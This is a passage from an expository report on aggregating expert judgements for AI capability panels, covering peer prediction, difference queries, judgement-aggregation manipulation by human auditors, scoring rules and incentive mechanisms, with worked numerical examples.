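| 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | −3 | 2 |

Every row produces the same reports. The organiser can find the right row by asking Expert 1 to predict Expert 2's report. Expert 1 knows that Expert 2 has seen the common signal. She expects Expert 2's private signal to be zero, so she predicts 3. The organiser then knows that both reports include this 3, so she subtracts it once and gets 5 + 2 − 3 = 4. With *n* experts who all share one common signal, the organiser adds up their reports and subtracts the prediction *n* − 1 times.

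Without the extra question, the organiser's best estimate when all the signals vary equally is the sum of the reports multiplied by 2/(*n* + 1), which here gives 7 × 2/3 ≈ 4.7. Frongillo and colleagues take this rule from Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). It leaves ((*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1))² of the variance unexplained, which is 11% for two experts, 67% for ten and 96% for a hundred, whereas asking the extra question leaves none unexplained.

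### Scoring answers against other answers

The method works only if experts answer truthfully, so Frongillo and colleagues allow only questions that the organiser can reward accurately. Their basic tool is the quadratic score. If an expert reports *r* and the outcome turns out to be *Y*, she receives

1 − (*r* − *Y*)².

An expert gets the highest score on average by reporting her mean estimate. Suppose she thinks an event has a 30% chance, and the outcome counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Her expected score is 1 − (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²) = 0.79 if she reports 0.3, 0.75 if she reports 0.5, and 0.70 if she reports 0.

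The organiser can score an expert's prediction of a colleague's report with the same formula, replacing *Y* with that report. Expert 2 has reason to be honest because the organiser scores her against the outcome, so Expert 1 does best by predicting what an honest Expert 2 would say.

This reasoning fails if the scoring is circular. If the organiser scored each expert only against the other, both could write 50 every time and receive full marks. Frongillo and colleagues therefore require that, if the organiser draws an arrow from each answer to whatever she scores it against, no path returns to its starting point and every path ends at the outcome. They call this condition DAG-elicitability, because a diagram of arrows with no loops is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. When a set of questions meets this condition, truthful answers are the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of answers from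 which no expert could expect to gain by changing hers alone.

The scores can't be calculated unless someone sees the outcome, which rarely happens with a capability panel. An organiser could still use the arithmetic that combines the answers, since it doesn't require the outcome, if she had other reasons to trust her auditors.

Extra questions also make elicitation more complex, and Frongillo and colleagues measure this complexity in three ways. Query complexity is the number of questions. Order complexity is the length of the longest chain of beliefs about beliefs. An estimate of the outcome has order 1, a prediction of someone's estimate has order 2, and a prediction of that prediction has order 3. Agent complexity is the largest number of experts whose beliefs matter to any one answer, including the person answering. Questions can be complex by one measure but simple by another, as these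 sets of questions for ten experts show.

| Questions | Number | Longest chain | Experts involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert estimates the outcome | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Nine estimate the outcome, and the tenth predicts the sum of their estimates | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Two experts take turns predicting each other's last answer, ten answers in all | 10 | 10 | 2 |

### Asking each expert what she adds

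The shared-signal example is easy because all the experts have seen the common signal. In a real panel, two auditors may share knowledge that a third lacks. Suppose three auditors are estimating a quantity, and their evidence raises or lowers the estimate by the following amounts.

| Evidence | Effect | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The record of the model's help | +3 | All three |
| Auditor 1's own experience | +2 | Auditor 1 |
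| Auditor 2's own experience | −1 | Auditor 2 |
| A beginners' course that two auditors taught | +2 | Auditors 2 and 3 |
| Auditor 3's own experience | +1 | Auditor 3 |

The true total is 7. The auditors report 5, 4 and 6, with an average of 5.

The organiser can recover the total with intersection queries, which reveal the evidence that a group of experts shares. Auditor 1 predicts that Auditor 2's estimate is 3, because the record is all they share. Auditors 1 and 3 also share 3, and Auditors 2 and 3 share 5. Auditor 3 expects Auditor 2 to predict 3 for Auditor 1's estimate, which is the evidence all three share. The organiser adds the estimates, subtracts what each pair shares, and adds back what all three share, since she has subtracted it once too often: 15 − (3 + 3 + 5) + 3 = 7. This method takes seven questions for three experts and would take 1,023 for ten.

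Difference queries need far fewer questions. The organiser puts the auditors in any order and asks each one how far she expects the truth to exceed the sum of the earlier auditors' answers. Auditor 1 has no one before her, so she gives her estimate of 5. Auditor 2 has not seen that answer, but she expects it to be 3 and the truth to be 4, so she says 1. Auditor 3 expects the truth to be 6, Auditor 1's answer to be 3, and Auditor 2's to be 2, because she knows about the course. She also says 1. The organiser adds up the answers and gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7.

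One question per expert is enough because the first auditor in the order who has a piece of evidence counts it, and everyone after her leaves it out. The course counts towards Auditor 2's answer but not Auditor 3's. Ordinary estimates also take *n* questions for *n* experts, so the organiser gets all the information without asking more questions. But the experts have more work to do, since the last one has to reason about everyone before her.

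### Fewer questions or shorter chains

An organiser may have time to ask only *d* questions in total among *n* experts. Frongillo and colleagues prove that the smallest error she can then guarantee is 1 − *d*/*n*, where error is the share of the variance that her answer fails to explain. With three questions and ten experts, that error is 70%. She achieves this by picking *d* experts at random and asking each one a difference query. In the worst case, every expert has equally important private evidence, so each expert she leaves out adds 1/*n* to the error, whatever she asks the others.

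The results are more encouraging if she can ask as many questions as she likes but the experts can't manage long chains of reasoning. Frongillo and colleagues limit both the length of the chain and the number of experts involved to *d*, and consider only rules that add up the answers with fixed weights. Their formulas give these worst-case errors.

| Experts | Estimates only (*d* = 1) | Predictions of a colleague too (*d* = 2) | One step further (*d* = 3) |
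|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 67% | at most 25% | at most 8% |
| 100 | 96% | at most 85% | at most 71% |

The change comes when *d* is near the square root of the number of experts. For 100 experts, a limit of 5 leaves an error of at most 42%, a limit of 10 at most 7%, and a limit of 20 about 0.1%. Nobody can reason reliably through ten layers of beliefs about beliefs, so this threshold is little practical help to a large panel. But most capability panels are small. With three auditors, the organiser needs only their estimates and one prediction for each pair. The best rule takes 6/7 of the sum of the estimates and subtracts 4/7 of the sum of the predictions. In the example, this gives 6/7 × 15 − 4/7 × 11 ≈ 6.6, close to the true 7.

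With 10 experts, the same approach would require 10 estimates and 45 predictions. Asking each expert one difference query would require only 10 questions, but the last expert would have to think about nine colleagues at once.

Frongillo and colleagues also suggest asking how uncertain each expert is. This helps in easier cases but doesn't improve the guarantee for the hardest ones. In the shared-signal example, Expert 1 is uncertain only about what Expert 2 knows privately. If Expert 1 is very uncertain, Expert 2 probably has important private evidence, so the organiser should give Expert 2's report more weight. Real auditors are also uncertain about things that nobody on the panel knows, so the organiser would have to separate the two kinds of uncertainty before interpreting their ranges this way.

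### Predicting a colleague's probability

A capability panel often has to judge a probability rather than a sum. *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Kong, 2024) studies this case for two forecasters. Suppose one gives a 70% chance of rain and the other gives 30%. The organiser knows that one of them has seen everything the other has and more, but not which one. If each is also asked to predict the other's forecast and both answer 30%, the 70% must come from the better-informed forecaster. She knows what her colleague is missing, while her colleague has no reason to expect her forecast to differ from his own. Worst-case regret in this situation is at least 0.0225 with the forecasts alone, but zero with the predictions as well.

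When the forecasters' evidence is independent given the outcome, predictions reduce the worst-case regret from at least 0.0225 to about 0.0026. This is equivalent to missing the best forecast by about 5 percentage points instead of at least 15. The 0.0026 figure is a numerical estimate of the regret of Kong's best rule. Both figures also hold if the forecasters have seen some of the same evidence, as auditors do when they read the same record.

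Other researchers have applied the idea to ordinary questions. In an example Kong gives from earlier work, two people name the US state closest to Africa. One says Florida, the other says Maine, and each predicts that the other will say Florida. The organiser should favour Maine, because someone who knows the less obvious answer usually also knows the common mistake. Kong reports that such predictions have significantly improved accuracy, so the evidence for belief queries is partly empirical.

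They can't help with the software library in this section's opening example. Auditor 1 expects Auditor 2 to say 50%, expects Auditor 2 to expect the same of her, and so on. Kong uses the same structure to show that even an infinite series of such questions may reveal nothing. But the organiser could settle the matter by asking each auditor which version her part of the program needs, which is an ordinary sub-judgement about the evidence rather than a question about beliefs.

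### From the model to a panel of auditors

Frongillo and colleagues' paper is a general theory of forecasting that does not discuss AI evaluation, so applying it to auditors is an inference. The arithmetic is easy to apply to them, though. Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, two auditors would both have guessed that 25 novices in 100 could act on a model's help. With the signals from the first example, they report 30 and 27, and Auditor 1 predicts that Auditor 2 will say 28. The organiser calculates 30 + 27 − 28 = 29, which is the right answer. The 25 cancels out, so she doesn't need to know it.

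The assumptions carry over less easily. The auditors must share a prior, including a common view of how their colleagues' evidence might turn out. Auditor 1 can predict 28 only if she knows what Auditor 2 has read and thinks Auditor 2's experience is as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it. A biologist who has never met the police officer on her panel may have no idea how the officer's experience would affect the estimate.

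The model also assumes that every difference between experts is information. In real panels, some of it is error. Two of SaferAI's experts, for example, misread what they were estimating. Averaging answers reduces such errors, but adding answers up accumulates them. One expert in FUSE scored answers about 9 points below the others. If she did the same on a difference query, she would lower a total by 9 points, but an average of three scores by only 3.

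A simple calculation shows how accurate the auditors would have to be for difference queries to beat the plain average. Suppose three auditors have read the same record and each has independent private evidence with variance *v*, all of which belongs in the true total. Careless slips add an independent error with variance *s*² to every answer. The expected squared error is then 3*s*² for difference queries and 4*v*/3 + *s*²/3 for the plain average, so difference queries are more accurate only if *s*² is less than half of *v*. If the auditors' private evidence typically moves an estimate by 10 points, their typical slip has to be smaller than about 7 points. Difference queries are also harder to answer than ordinary questions, so they are likely to cause larger slips.

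The assumption that signals add up fits many audit questions poorly. In the running example, uplift requires both correct help and a novice who can act on it. Suppose each premise has a 50% chance of being true, and each of two specialists knows whether a different one is true. A specialist puts the chance of uplift at 50% if their premise is true and at zero if it is false. Each would predict 25% for the other, halfway between these answers. The table compares the average of their verdicts with the shared-signal formula, which adds the verdicts and subtracts the prediction.

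| Premises that are true | Correct answer | Average | Sum minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| One | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | −25% |

The extra question helps most when the danger is real, but using it also produces an impossible negative probability when neither premise is true. Compared with always guessing 25%, averaging removes half of the expected squared error and the formula removes two thirds. Asking each specialist directly about her own premise would remove all of it. Neyman and Roughgarden's guarantees for averaging don't cover this example because they require diminishing returns, and here the second specialist's evidence removes twice as much of the error once the organiser has the first's.

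A belief query helps an organiser find out how much of the auditors' evidence overlaps, even if she doesn't know what the evidence is. Asking about a stage of an auditor's reasoning reveals the evidence or how the auditor interpreted it, but the organiser must know which questions to ask. Frongillo and colleagues' results do not show that asking auditors about their reasoning stages would make the panel more accurate.

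With good records, an organiser might need neither kind of question. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) studies experts whose reporting habits are known across many kinds of case and whose probabilities are right on average. One example has three equally common kinds of case. Expert 1 can't tell the first two apart, so she gives both a probability of 30%, and gives the third 70%. Expert 2 gives the first 10% and the other two 60%. The first kind must therefore have a probability of 10%. The first two average 30%, so the second must have 50%, and the third has 70%. Combining the two experts' habits gives a better forecaster than either of them. Tang and Zhang show that a computer can find such combinations efficiently if the combined forecaster may use some randomness, but that the problem is intractable in general if it may not. A hospital may have thousands of past cases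 from which to learn its doctors' habits, but a capability panel has only a few.

A cautious organiser could still ask each auditor to give her own estimate and predict each colleague's, without putting the predictions into a formula. If Auditor 1 expects Auditor 2 to say 28 and Auditor 2 says 15, then Auditor 2 has misread something, knows something that Auditor 1 doesn't, or interprets the same evidence differently. The organiser can then ask Auditor 2 which part of the record, or of her own experience, led her to 15.

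## Can experts be given reason to answer sub-questions truthfully?

An auditor may answer a sub-question untruthfully because checking is tedious, because she wants the panel to reach a particular verdict, or because an honest answer could damage her reputation or lose her a client. Suppose the sub-question is whether the model's help is correct. One auditor says "yes" without running the code, because it looks tidy. Another is sure that novices could never use the help, so she says "no" to stop the panel from finding uplift. A third gives the answer she thinks the developer would like, hoping to be hired again. Unlike people under a halo effect, all three know that they aren't reporting a considered opinion.

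*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problems in product reviews and academic refereeing. Forming an opinion takes effort that benefits only other people, and raters may want to be nice, fear retaliation or have conflicts of interest. But lack of effort isn't always the main problem. In a large sample from 1999, eBay users left feedback on more than half of their transactions without being paid.

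### Changing the verdict by misreporting a premise

In the running example, premise-based voting finds uplift even though Auditors 2 and 3 reject that conclusion. Either of them can prevent this by answering falsely about the one premise they accept. Auditor 2 would say that the help is wrong, and Auditor 3 would say that a novice could not act on it.

| Answers given | Votes that the help is correct | Votes that a novice could act on it | Panel's verdict |
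|---|---|---|---|
| All truthful | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| Auditor 2 denies the first premise | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | No |
| Auditor 3 denies the second premise | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | No |

Both auditors could do this without being corrupt, because each sincerely believes that "no" is the right verdict and has to lie about a premise to get it.

In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List distinguish the opportunity to manipulate a vote, which depends only on the voting rule, from the incentive to do so, which also depends on what the auditors want. They prove that a rule offers no opportunity to manipulate if and only if the panel's answer to each question depends only on the auditors' answers to that question, and an extra vote for an answer never turns the panel against it. Premise-based voting fails the first condition, while verdict-based voting meets both but leaves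 the premises undecided.

A more sophisticated rule would not avoid this choice. Dietrich and List prove that when questions are connected as two premises and a verdict are, only a dictatorship meets four requirements together. In a dictatorship, one auditor's answers always become the panel's. The requirements are that the rule accept any consistent set of answers from each auditor, give a complete and consistent result, allow either answer to every question, and offer no opportunity for manipulation.

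An organiser can avoid this problem by dropping one of the requirements. She could let the panel leave some questions open and accept an answer only if a large enough majority supports it. With three auditors, Dietrich and List's formula for the size of that majority requires unanimity. The auditors in the running example are not unanimous on either premise or on the verdict, so the panel would leave all three questions open. Simple majority voting also works if the auditors can be ordered from left to right so that, on every question, those who say "yes" are all on one side of those who say "no". The panel's answers then always match those of the middle auditor. Auditors 1, 2 and 3 cannot be ordered this way, but Dietrich and List mention the hope that discussion might bring a group closer to such an ordering.

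Whether an auditor would use the opportunity depends on what she cares about. Dietrich and List call people outcome-oriented if they care only that the group reaches their own verdict, and reason-oriented if they care only that it agrees with them on the premises. A reason-oriented auditor has nothing to gain from lying under premise-based voting. Auditor 2 might be reason-oriented if she knew the developer would use the panel's opinion on correctness to design the next round of tests.

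An outcome-oriented auditor has no better strategy than to affirm both premises if she accepts the verdict and deny both if she rejects it. If every auditor does this, the votes on each premise match the votes on the verdict, so premise-based voting always reaches the same result as voting on the verdict directly. With three auditors who are each right about each premise 70% of the time, this would raise the share of real dangers that premise-based voting misses from 38.5% to 51.5%. It would also give the developer a false record of the panel's reasons.

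Strategic auditors don't always do this much damage. De Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, prove that premise-based voting makes better use of information than outcome-based voting in any finite group whose members are rational and all want the right decision, although the advantage is marginal in large groups. Outcome-oriented voters instead want the group to agree with them. An organiser can't choose her auditors' motives, but she can tell them how the developer will use their answers on the premises. She can also ask each auditor about only one premise, which gives them less reason to form a view on the verdict.

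She shouldn't rely on manipulation being difficult, because with two premises and three auditors, anyone can see how to do it. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) proves that finding a successful manipulation of premise-based voting is NP-complete in general, but this means only that no known method is fast for every large case.

Experts can manipulate numerical results too. When the auditors estimated that 30, 15 and 45 novices in 100 could act on the help, the mean was 30. If Auditor 2 had written 0 instead of 15, the mean would have fallen to 25. The median would have stayed at 30, so it offers some protection on a single question. But she could still lower the product of two medians by misreporting her answer to the other question.

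### Outcomes that never arrive

If the truth eventually becomes known, an organiser can pay auditors by the quadratic score or another proper scoring rule, under which honest answers earn the highest expected payment. Miller and colleagues list four situations in which this fails: there is no objective outcome, the outcome is private, the outcome depends on the ratings themselves, or the outcome arrives too late to motivate anyone.

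A capability panel can face all four of these problems. Experts may disagree about how much uplift is "meaningful" even when they know how many novices succeeded. A criminal who used a model won't announce it. If the panel warns of a danger and the developer adds a safeguard, the attack may never happen, and the experts who were right will look like alarmists. An attack that does happen may come years after the panel has finished its work.

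In the third situation, an expert can earn more by lying. Suppose that a single auditor puts the chance of serious misuse at 30%, and that the developer will withhold the model if she says 25% or more. If she tells the truth, the developer withholds the model, nobody learns the outcome, and she receives nothing. If she says 24%, the developer releases it, and her expected quadratic score is 1 − (0.3 × 0.76² + 0.7 × 0.24²) ≈ 0.79. A fixed fee of 0.8125 whenever the developer withholds the model would remove this incentive to lie, because an honest auditor expects to score that much when her belief is at the threshold. But she would then earn the same fee for saying 30% as for saying 90%, so she would have no reason to work out which is right.

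Conditional steps pose a further problem because nobody observes the second step of an attack if the first one fails. If the organiser pays for the second answer only when the first step succeeds, experts still do best by answering truthfully, but their incentive to do so is weaker. An auditor who believes the probability is 30% but reports 50% lowers her expected score by 0.04 if the second step is certain to be tested, but by only 0.004 if the first step succeeds one time in ten.

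### A check for each stage

Although the organiser can't observe the harm, she can check some of the stages that lead to the verdict.

| Stage | What to score the answer against | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model say? | The transcript, or a second reader's notes | Whether the auditor saw which parts mattered |
| Is the help correct? | A specialist's test in an isolated laboratory or computer system | Steps too dangerous to test |
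| If it is correct, could a novice act on it? | A trial with novices on a harmless task of similar difficulty | The persistence of someone who wants to do harm |
| Is the uplift meaningful? | A randomised uplift trial, with a numerical threshold fixed beforehand | Whether the threshold is in the right place |

The third check can still be run if the second shows that the help is wrong. A specialist can correct the instructions before the novices receive them, so the trial tests the conditional question that the auditor answered. The organiser could not do this in a real attack, so a failure at the first step would leave no evidence about the later ones.

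A small trial is enough to pay auditors fairly. With only 20 novices, the share who succeed is a noisy measure of the true figure, but the noise lowers every auditor's expected quadratic score by the same amount, so it does not change which answer pays best.

The organiser doesn't have to check every answer. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) describes spot checks as a standard but expensive remedy in crowdsourcing. If the organiser checks one answer in ten and pays ten times as much for it, an auditor who cares only about her average earnings has the same incentive as if every answer were checked. The organiser should choose the answers at random after the auditors have submitted them, so that the auditors can't tell in advance which ones will be checked and the panel's verdict can't influence the selection.

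Some answers will still be untestable, such as whether a criminal group would keep trying for months after repeated failures. The organiser can only compare these answers with those of other auditors.

### Scoring one auditor against another

Simply paying auditors to agree would discourage anyone with an unusual observation from reporting it. Miller and colleagues' peer-prediction method avoids this by treating each report as evidence about what a colleague will say. The organiser uses an auditor's report to calculate the probability of each answer the colleague might give, then pays the auditor according to how well those probabilities fit the colleague's actual answer. With the logarithmic scoring rule, Auditor 1's payment is

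ln P(Auditor 2's report | Auditor 1's report).

Miller and colleagues' numerical example is easy to apply to auditors. In the auditors' version, the help is equally likely to be sound or flawed. An auditor who examines it has an 85% chance of getting the impression that it is right if it is sound, and a 45% chance if it is flawed. Her overall chance is therefore 65%.

Suppose Auditor 1 thinks the help is wrong. By Bayes' rule, there is still a 54% chance that Auditor 2 will think it is right. If the organiser paid for agreement, Auditor 1 would therefore do better to say "right". Under the logarithmic rule, the organiser pays her as follows.

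| Auditor 1 reports | Auditor 2 reports "right" | Auditor 2 reports "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| "Right" | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| "Wrong" | −0.62 | −0.77 |

If the auditor honestly says "wrong", her expected payment is 0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.77) ≈ −0.69. If she says "right", it is about −0.75, so honesty pays better. The organiser can add a constant to every payment so that nobody owes money. The auditor doesn't need to do the calculation herself, as long as she trusts the organiser to do it.

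The organiser can also multiply the payments to reward effort, but the multiplier may have to be large. In this example, an auditor who says "right" without examining the help expects −0.656 points, while one who examines it and reports honestly expects −0.632. If a proper examination takes $100 worth of her time, the organiser would have to pay more than $4,100 per point to make it worthwhile. Her pay would then vary by about $3,700 depending on what a colleague says, and the method assumes that she is indifferent to that risk.

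It also assumes that everyone starts from the same prior, and that the organiser knows both the prior and how often auditors get each impression. Miller and colleagues discuss estimating these from past reviews. A website with thousands of reviews can do this, but a capability panel that meets a few times a year would have to guess. Honesty is also only an equilibrium, meaning that each auditor does best by telling the truth if she expects her colleagues to do the same.

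### Answers that are more common than expected

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, offers a method for questions whose truth nobody can establish. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The main part of the score for an answer is

ln (actual share giving the answer / predicted share giving the answer),

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. A second part rewards accurate predictions.

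Of 100 security experts asked whether a novice could act on the help, suppose 30% say "yes", but the experts' average prediction was that 20% would. Each "yes" then scores ln(0.30 / 0.20) ≈ 0.41 and each "no" scores ln(0.70 / 0.80) ≈ −0.13. The minority scores higher because its answer was more common than the experts had predicted. An expert who believes "yes" treats her own opinion as evidence of how common it is, so she expects more "yes" answers than an expert who believes "no" does. She therefore expects to score highest by answering truthfully, even if she thinks she is in the minority.

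Prelec's method, unlike Miller and colleagues', doesn't require the organiser to know the prior, though the respondents must still share one. His guarantee is for large groups, and on a panel of three, one changed vote moves the actual share of votes for an answer by 33 percentage points.

Even truthful answers may not reveal what the experts know together, as with the two auditors and the software library. Publishing the answers and asking again may not help, so the organiser needs the experts' reasons as well as their probabilities. *Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely possibilities. In our setting, these could be that a program works, has a fault in its first part, or has a fault in its second. Two experts have each ruled out a different fault, so both give a 50% probability that the program works. Once they see each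 other's answers, they may settle on 100%, 50%, or something like 69%, depending on whether they think they have ruled out the same fault or different ones.

### The answer that is easiest to agree on

The main objection to paying auditors for matching their colleagues is that they can match without looking at the evidence. In the peer-prediction example, if everyone always says "right", each auditor receives −0.34, better than the average of −0.63 for honest work. Nobody gains by being the only honest one, since an auditor who says "wrong" when the colleague says "right" receives −0.62 instead of −0.34.

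Prelec's score rewards such a pact less. If everyone says "yes" and predicts that everyone else will, the actual and predicted shares of "yes" are equal, so the answer earns ln 1 = 0. Another way to discourage the pact is to pay people according to the mutual information between their answers, which measures how much one person's answers reveal about another's over many cases. People who always give the same answer earn nothing under this scheme, because their answers reveal nothing about anyone else's.

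Neither reply deals with raters who coordinate on something real but easy to see. Kong and Schoenebeck credit this objection to Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown and illustrate it with students grading essays. A grader can judge an essay's quality, its writing or its length. Good and bad essays are equally common, and a grader judges quality correctly 70% of the time, writing 90% of the time and length every time. The last column below gives one of the measures of mutual information that Kong and Schoenebeck define. It compares how often each of the four possible pairs of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the two graders' answers were unrelated, and adds up the absolute differences.

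| What both graders judge | How often they agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 58% | 0.16 |
| Writing | 82% | 0.64 |
| Length | 100% | 1.00 |

Both payment methods would pay graders most for measuring length. On a capability panel, auditors could similarly earn more by reporting whether the model's answer sounds confident than by testing whether it is correct.

Kong and Schoenebeck's solution assumes that people with more expertise, or who have made more effort, know what those with less would believe. For example, someone who has graded an essay carefully can also say what grade it would get from a person who checked only the grammar. Their mechanism therefore lets graders report the superficial judgements alongside their own, and it pays more for information that is harder to get. This could work because, once everyone knows whether the writing is good, two graders' opinions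 of the writing share no further information, while their opinions of the essay's quality still have mutual information of about 0.10.

An organiser could ask each auditor what she found when she ran the code and what a colleague who had only skimmed it would say. Two of Kong and Schoenebeck's three mechanisms require the organiser to know in advance which kind of evidence is better. With the third, this hierarchy can be inferred from the answers, but only if there are a large number of tasks. The assumption that there is a hierarchy also suits some panels better than others. A specialist who has tested the code probably knows what a casual reader would think, but a microbiologist and a police officer have different kinds of expertise and can't be ranked in this way.

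### Paying for explanations

Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, design a payment for explanations as well as beliefs. Experts arrive one at a time and read everything their predecessors wrote. Each gives a probability and decides whether to write an explanation, which takes effort. After each report, a supervisor with no private information states their own probability. Once the outcome is known, each expert receives

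*a* × [ln (supervisor's probability for the true outcome after her report) − ln (the same probability before it)],

where *a* sets the size of the payment. The supervisor also earns more for accurate probabilities.

If an expert raises the supervisor's probability of an event from 40% to 60% and the event happens, she earns *a* × ln (0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41*a*. If it doesn't happen, she loses the same amount. If her own probability is 60%, she expects to earn about 0.08*a*, so *a* must be more than about $1,230 to compensate her for an explanation that takes $100 worth of her time.

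But this payment alone gives her no reason to explain her answer. A supervisor who trusts her will move to 60% as soon as she says "60%", and explaining would only take up her time. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore have the supervisor commit to ignoring any report without an explanation. The supervisor has reason to agree, because explanations let later experts see which evidence they already have and avoid counting it twice. In their model, if any two experts share half their evidence, three experts who give only probabilities provide on average as much evidence as 1.5 experts who share none. With explanations, they provide as much as 1.75 to 2.

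Experts have a stronger incentive to report their beliefs truthfully than their explanations. An expert who misstates her probability expects to lose money, but she could give any explanation that fits her true probability and earn the same amount. For example, an auditor might say that a novice would stall at the third step when she thinks it would be the fifth. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying each expert for the accuracy of the supervisor's later probabilities, since only an expert's real reasons help the experts who follow.

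The payments still depend on an outcome. For questions without one, Srinivasan and colleagues sketch a version that has a small chance of stopping after each report and uses the final probability in place of the truth. An expert then can't be sure who will report last, and later experts can correct a misleading explanation. This seems less reassuring for a panel of three auditors than for a long line of strangers, because few people report after each auditor and all three may work for the same company. Osipov and Osipov propose something similar, a play-money market with a chat, in which a random draw weighted by the final price decides who wins.

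These mechanisms are mathematical proposals, not descriptions of how AI evaluators pay their auditors. Srinivasan and colleagues leave experiments to future work. Osipov and Osipov describe a related laboratory experiment where people traded on the order in which three genes activate one another. When each person's information was private and others could learn about it only from prices, the market failed to combine it in half the cases. When the information was public, the final price matched the correct probability every time. This is good evidence for getting people to share their reasons instead of leaving others to infer them from numbers. It doesn't show that payments would make people share honestly, because the experimenter made the information public.

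### When no one can check a colleague

All the methods for scoring auditors against each other work only if the auditors' evidence overlaps. If Auditor 1's evidence is unrelated to what Auditor 2 has seen, her report can't help predict his. *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2026) studies what an organiser can do in that case when everyone who reports to her has the same bias.

Their simplest example can be applied to a decision about releasing a model. Two employees each examine a different half of the evidence, and each half is equally likely to be bad (−1), neutral (0) or good (+1). The value of a release to the company's board is the sum of these two scores, so the board wants to release only when the sum is positive. The value to each employee is the sum plus 3, so they always want a release. If one employee had seen all the evidence, the board could learn nothing from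 them.

With two employees, the board can commit to a strange rule. It rejects the model if the reported total is negative, releases it if the total is zero, and releases it with probability 1/3 if the total is positive. Suppose an employee's half is neutral and they are tempted to call it good. If the colleague reports "bad", the lie turns a rejection into a release, and the liar gains 2. If the colleague reports "neutral", the lie cuts the probability of release from 1 to 1/3, and the liar loses 2. If the colleague reports "good", the lie changes nothing. The three cases are equally likely, so lying gains nothing on average.

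The board does better with this rule than with no information, but it gives up much of the possible gain to keep the reports honest. It gains 4/27 (about 0.15) on average, compared with 4/9 (about 0.44) if it knew the truth. Best and colleagues show that even with very many people, the optimal rule still rejects when the reports are extremely favourable, and the organiser still falls short of what she could achieve if she knew the truth.

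A developer is unlikely to commit to rejecting the models that look safest, and one that did would be tempted to break the commitment. It is therefore more practical not to divide the evidence so completely. Giving each stage to a different auditor keeps the others from influencing her answer, but nobody can check it if only she sees the evidence for that stage. Having two auditors work separately on the same stage would keep most of this protection and still allow their answers to be compared.

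### Auditors who want to be hired again

An auditor who worries about her reputation may copy a colleague instead of reporting what she found. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of economic models, explains why. If all able experts see the same thing, an expert who disagrees with the previous speaker risks looking incompetent, so she ignores her own information and repeats the earlier answer. Changing the order of speakers helps only partly. The same copying could occur in Srinivasan and colleagues' procedure, in which each expert reads the earlier reports before answering. A panel could reduce this risk by having everyone submit a first answer privately before sharing explanations.

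Payments for accuracy are a poor defence against an auditor's interest in pleasing the developer. Proper scoring rules punish small lies much less than large ones, and near a threshold a small lie is enough to change the developer's decision. The auditor in the earlier example believes 30% and knows that the developer will withhold the model at 25% or more. Even if she were certain to be scored against the outcome, saying 24% would lower her expected quadratic score by only 0.06² = 0.0036. At $10,000 per point, she would lose $36, far less than another contract is likely to be worth.

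Voting rules don't solve this problem either. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company's owner who accepts that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming but doesn't want the group to say so, because taxes would rise. Verdict-based voting gives people no reason to lie if they want the group to share their opinion, but the owner wants the group to reject his. An auditor who believes a model is dangerous but wants the panel to clear it is in the same position. The organiser would have to change what the auditor stands to gain, for example by having someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditors and settling their future work before they report.
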